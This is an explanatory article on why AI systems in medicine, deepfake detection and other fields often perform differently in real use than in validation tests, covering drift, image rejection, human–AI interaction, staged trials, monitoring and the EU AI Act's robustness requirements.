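Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an evaluation at a large academic centre in which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC, the same measure as AUROC, was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The model worked badly at that centre, but these figures don't show whether the cause was a different mix of patients, different record-keeping or a model that was weak from the start.

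Scores can also be higher at a new hospital. In another part of the chest X-ray competition, models were tested on detecting six rare findings without having been given labels for them in training. Every model did better on 79 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) than on 305 images from the Spanish collection that had supplied the training data.

Dong and colleagues give good reasons not to conclude that the models transfer well. Scoliosis, a curved spine, accounted for 80% of the Spanish test images and 35% of the American ones, and average precision depends on how common each finding is. Radiologists also selected the American images from 159 candidates, keeping only those where they could confirm a finding, which may have removed the ambiguous cases. The two sets also differed in resolution, brightness and the direction of the X-ray beam. With so many differences and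 only 79 images, a rise or fall in performance would be weak evidence about the effect of the hospital itself.

### Deepfakes in circulation

Deepfake detectors classify a video, audio recording or image as genuine or AI-made. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media, mostly from social networks, that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The table gives the AUC of six open-source detectors. The last column gives their AUC after further training on 60% of the collection and testing on the rest.

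| Detector | Medium | Tests in the original papers | Media from 2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure seems too high, since the results in their table give 41%. But even a 41% fall is worse than it sounds, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

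The new media differ from the older test data in almost every way, so the drop alone doesn't show what caused it. With further training, the same audio networks improved from chance level to above 0.9, so their design was not the main obstacle. Two video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. Further training reduced this gap to about 5%. The retrained audio detectors were still about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add, and people could not identify a cause for many errors.

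Hard cases are more common in the collection than on a social network because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so detectors could be more accurate on a social network. However, two choices by Chandra and colleagues may have raised the scores. They left a file out of a detector's score if the detector couldn't process it, and they relied partly on commercial detectors to label audio whose source they couldn't trace, which probably favors those detectors. Even so, the best accuracy by any commercial detector, in versions from late 2024, was only 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images.

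Newer detectors may do better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists several other tests with similar results. In one, simple changes to media quality defeated most open-source detectors.

### Drift in an unchanged model

A model's accuracy can change after release even if nobody alters the model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. None was retrained or given new alert thresholds during the study. Kopanitsa compared their validation results with their performance in the first six months of use and afterwards.

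Calibration got worse in all four systems, often before there was any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A standard check fits a line on the logit scale:

logit(actual risk) = *α* + *β* · logit(predicted risk)

Perfect calibration gives *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. Suppose a model predicts risks of 10%, 20% and 40% for three groups, and a change in treatment halves the actual risks to 5%, 10% and 20%. The order of the groups is unchanged, so the AUC can stay the same. But a hospital that treats every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more will now treat patients whose actual risk is 10%, and a developer who monitored only the AUC would miss this.

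The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs and delayed data than with changes in the patient population. A new records system, for instance, might deliver laboratory results after the model has made its prediction. The data are observational, so something else may have caused both the missing inputs and the decline. The study left out systems that developers frequently retrained, and its results may not apply to them.

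### Images that the system refused

Google Health's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand shows that an accurate model can still be hard to use. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs taken by nurses. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They report that clinics with limited resources had difficulty producing images that met the model's quality standards.

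The system rejected images it classified as too poor to assess. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article, reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images from nurses who were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

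Accuracy on a validation set of good photographs gives no information about any of this. If a system rejects a share *r* of its inputs and its accuracy on the others is *a*, the share of inputs that receive a correct automatic answer is

(1 − *r*) × *a*

With *r* = 20% and *a* = 90%, this is 72%. Rejection can also make accuracy look better, because the hardest images drop out of the calculation. Developers should therefore report the rejection rate with the accuracy.

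Rejecting a bad image is still often better than guessing. The problem in Thailand was largely that a rejected image led automatically to a referral. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed this during the study by having eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the model.

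The system's accuracy held up well in the same national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and had about the same rate of false alarms. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease. Judging whether the system was ready requires both the accuracy figures and the nurses' complaints, since either alone could mislead.

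### What people do with the answers

A model may also perform well on its own but give its users little help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, as a control group, any source they liked.

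| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group. Participants were randomly assigned, so this comparison is stronger evidence than most deployment studies offer. It is less clear why the models did not help. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

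The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. A higher score on complete case descriptions wouldn't show this, so a developer would have to test the newer models with people again.

### When the hold-out score is too pessimistic

A hold-out score can also be misleadingly low. If a factory camera has fixed lighting and a clear view, its images won't contain checkerboards or painted-over squares, so both perturbations have a weight of zero. The invented model's 66% on such images then does not affect its deployed accuracy of 88.2%.

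Giving the hold-out score too much weight can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a competing model scores 92% on the original set, 88% on the perturbed set and only 50% on the hold-out set. With 70% clean inputs and an unfamiliar share *u*, the two deployed accuracies in percentage points are

invented model: 88.2 − 18*u*

competing model: 90.8 − 38*u*

They are equal when *u* = 0.13, so despite its poor hold-out score, the competing model is better if fewer than 13% of inputs have unfamiliar perturbations.

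Some real changes also do little harm. In StreetView StoreFronts, for example, a different camera raised the error rate by less than 2 points. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that most models had an AUC of at least 0.90 on data from other settings, usually with a modest loss of sensitivity. Excess false alarms and poor calibration were more common problems. None of the reviewed studies tested a model in live clinical use, so these results don't cover rejected images or users' mistakes.

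Developers can check whether a condition is absent by inspecting a random sample of inputs. If none of *n* sampled inputs has it, its true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, if 1,000 inputs include none with a hidden subject, the share of such inputs is probably below 0.3%, in which case they lower the invented model's average accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

A rare condition can still matter if mistakes in it do enough harm. Suppose hidden subjects make up 0.3% of inputs, the model gets 34% of them wrong, and each of these mistakes does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Hidden subjects then account for about 90% of the expected harm. Passing an artificial hold-out set may therefore be worthwhile for a self-driving car but largely irrelevant for a photo album.

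### Trials in stages

Developers can measure the gap between a system's validation scores and its performance in use before they rely on the system. The 2026 review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* describes what different kinds of tests can detect.

| Test | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Random split of patients | New patients from the same mixture |
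| Sites kept out of training | Different equipment and populations |
| Data from a later period | Changes in clinical practice |
| Institutions in other places | Transfer to new institutions |
| Prospective use | Workflow, how common the disease is, and how people respond |

Prospective use means that the system processes new cases as they arrive. It can begin in what *TRIAGE* calls silent deployment or shadow mode, where the system makes predictions but clinicians don't see them. Patients face no risk from its mistakes. The developers learn which inputs the system receives and how often it rejects them, but not how clinicians would react to its answers.

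Developers can also use shadow mode to measure the weights with little effort. Suppose they sort 400 random inputs into clean, familiar and unfamiliar, and the true shares are 70%, 15% and 15%. Combining the measured shares with the invented model's three scores gives an estimate of deployed accuracy with a standard error of about 0.4 points, if the scores themselves are exact. Finding the correct answers for the same 400 inputs and counting the model's mistakes gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. The weighted estimate is more precise, but unlike the direct count, it assumes that the model's accuracy under each condition is the same in use as in the test. It therefore makes sense to do both and investigate if the results disagree.

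After that, clinicians can start to use the system's answers under supervision. In the Thai trial, regional retina specialists checked every image, which protected patients and provided a direct comparison with the system. To find out whether a system helps patients, hospitals need to compare care with and without it, ideally by random assignment. The brain-imaging review cites a stroke trial of this kind, in which randomly chosen groups introduced an AI system. The system shortened the time between a patient's arrival and the procedure to remove a clot. Time to treatment is closer to what matters than accuracy on scans, although the review notes that a benefit to patients is harder to establish.

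### Monitoring after release

A trial shows only how a system performs during the trial, and Kopanitsa's four systems all later got worse in some way. Monitoring accuracy directly is slow because someone has to establish the correct answers, which in medicine may take months to appear in the records. Developers would also need correct answers for about 1,200 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 88.2% to 85.5% with a standard test.

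A change in the inputs is much easier to detect. If the share of unfamiliar perturbations rises from zero to 15%, a random sample of 50 images will contain seven or eight of them on average, and spotting them doesn't require the correct labels. Kopanitsa's results support this kind of monitoring, since missing inputs and data delays were early signs of trouble. A rise in the rejection rate would be another sign.

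Such signals can raise false alarms, and they miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal. In the calibration example, a new treatment halved the actual risks without necessarily changing the model's inputs. Developers therefore still need to label a random sample at regular intervals. The sample must include inputs on which the model raised no alert, because otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed.

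Monitoring is only useful if someone acts on the results. Before release, the developers should decide which changes will lead them to investigate, recalibrate the model or withdraw it, and who has the authority to do so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that the article sets no metrics or thresholds. The article does not require developers to test perturbation types that they left out of training, so a developer could presumably offer a good score on the types used in training as evidence of robustness.

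The Act leaves the details to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but regulators presume that a system that meets them complies with the law. The European standards bodies were due to finish them by April 30, 2025, but by late that year expected to finish in early 2026. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by then, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. A planned third part of the series is meant to cover adversarial robustness and shifts in data.

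An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards won't be enough, because the right test depends on the use. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer model against six adversarial attacks, and the other tested a tuberculosis model by moving from Chinese to American X-rays. Both measured AUC before and after the change, but neither test could replace the other. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose separate standards for each field, with lists of relevant perturbations and a shared collection of test methods that developers can add to. This would make it harder to choose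 only convenient tests. But developers might train on everything in a published list, so regulators would need to withhold some perturbation types or replace them regularly.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems in use, with tools they define during development. National authorities must set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test a system under supervision in real or nearly real conditions. A sandbox for the Thai eye-screening system, for instance, could have included badly lit rooms and slow internet connections.
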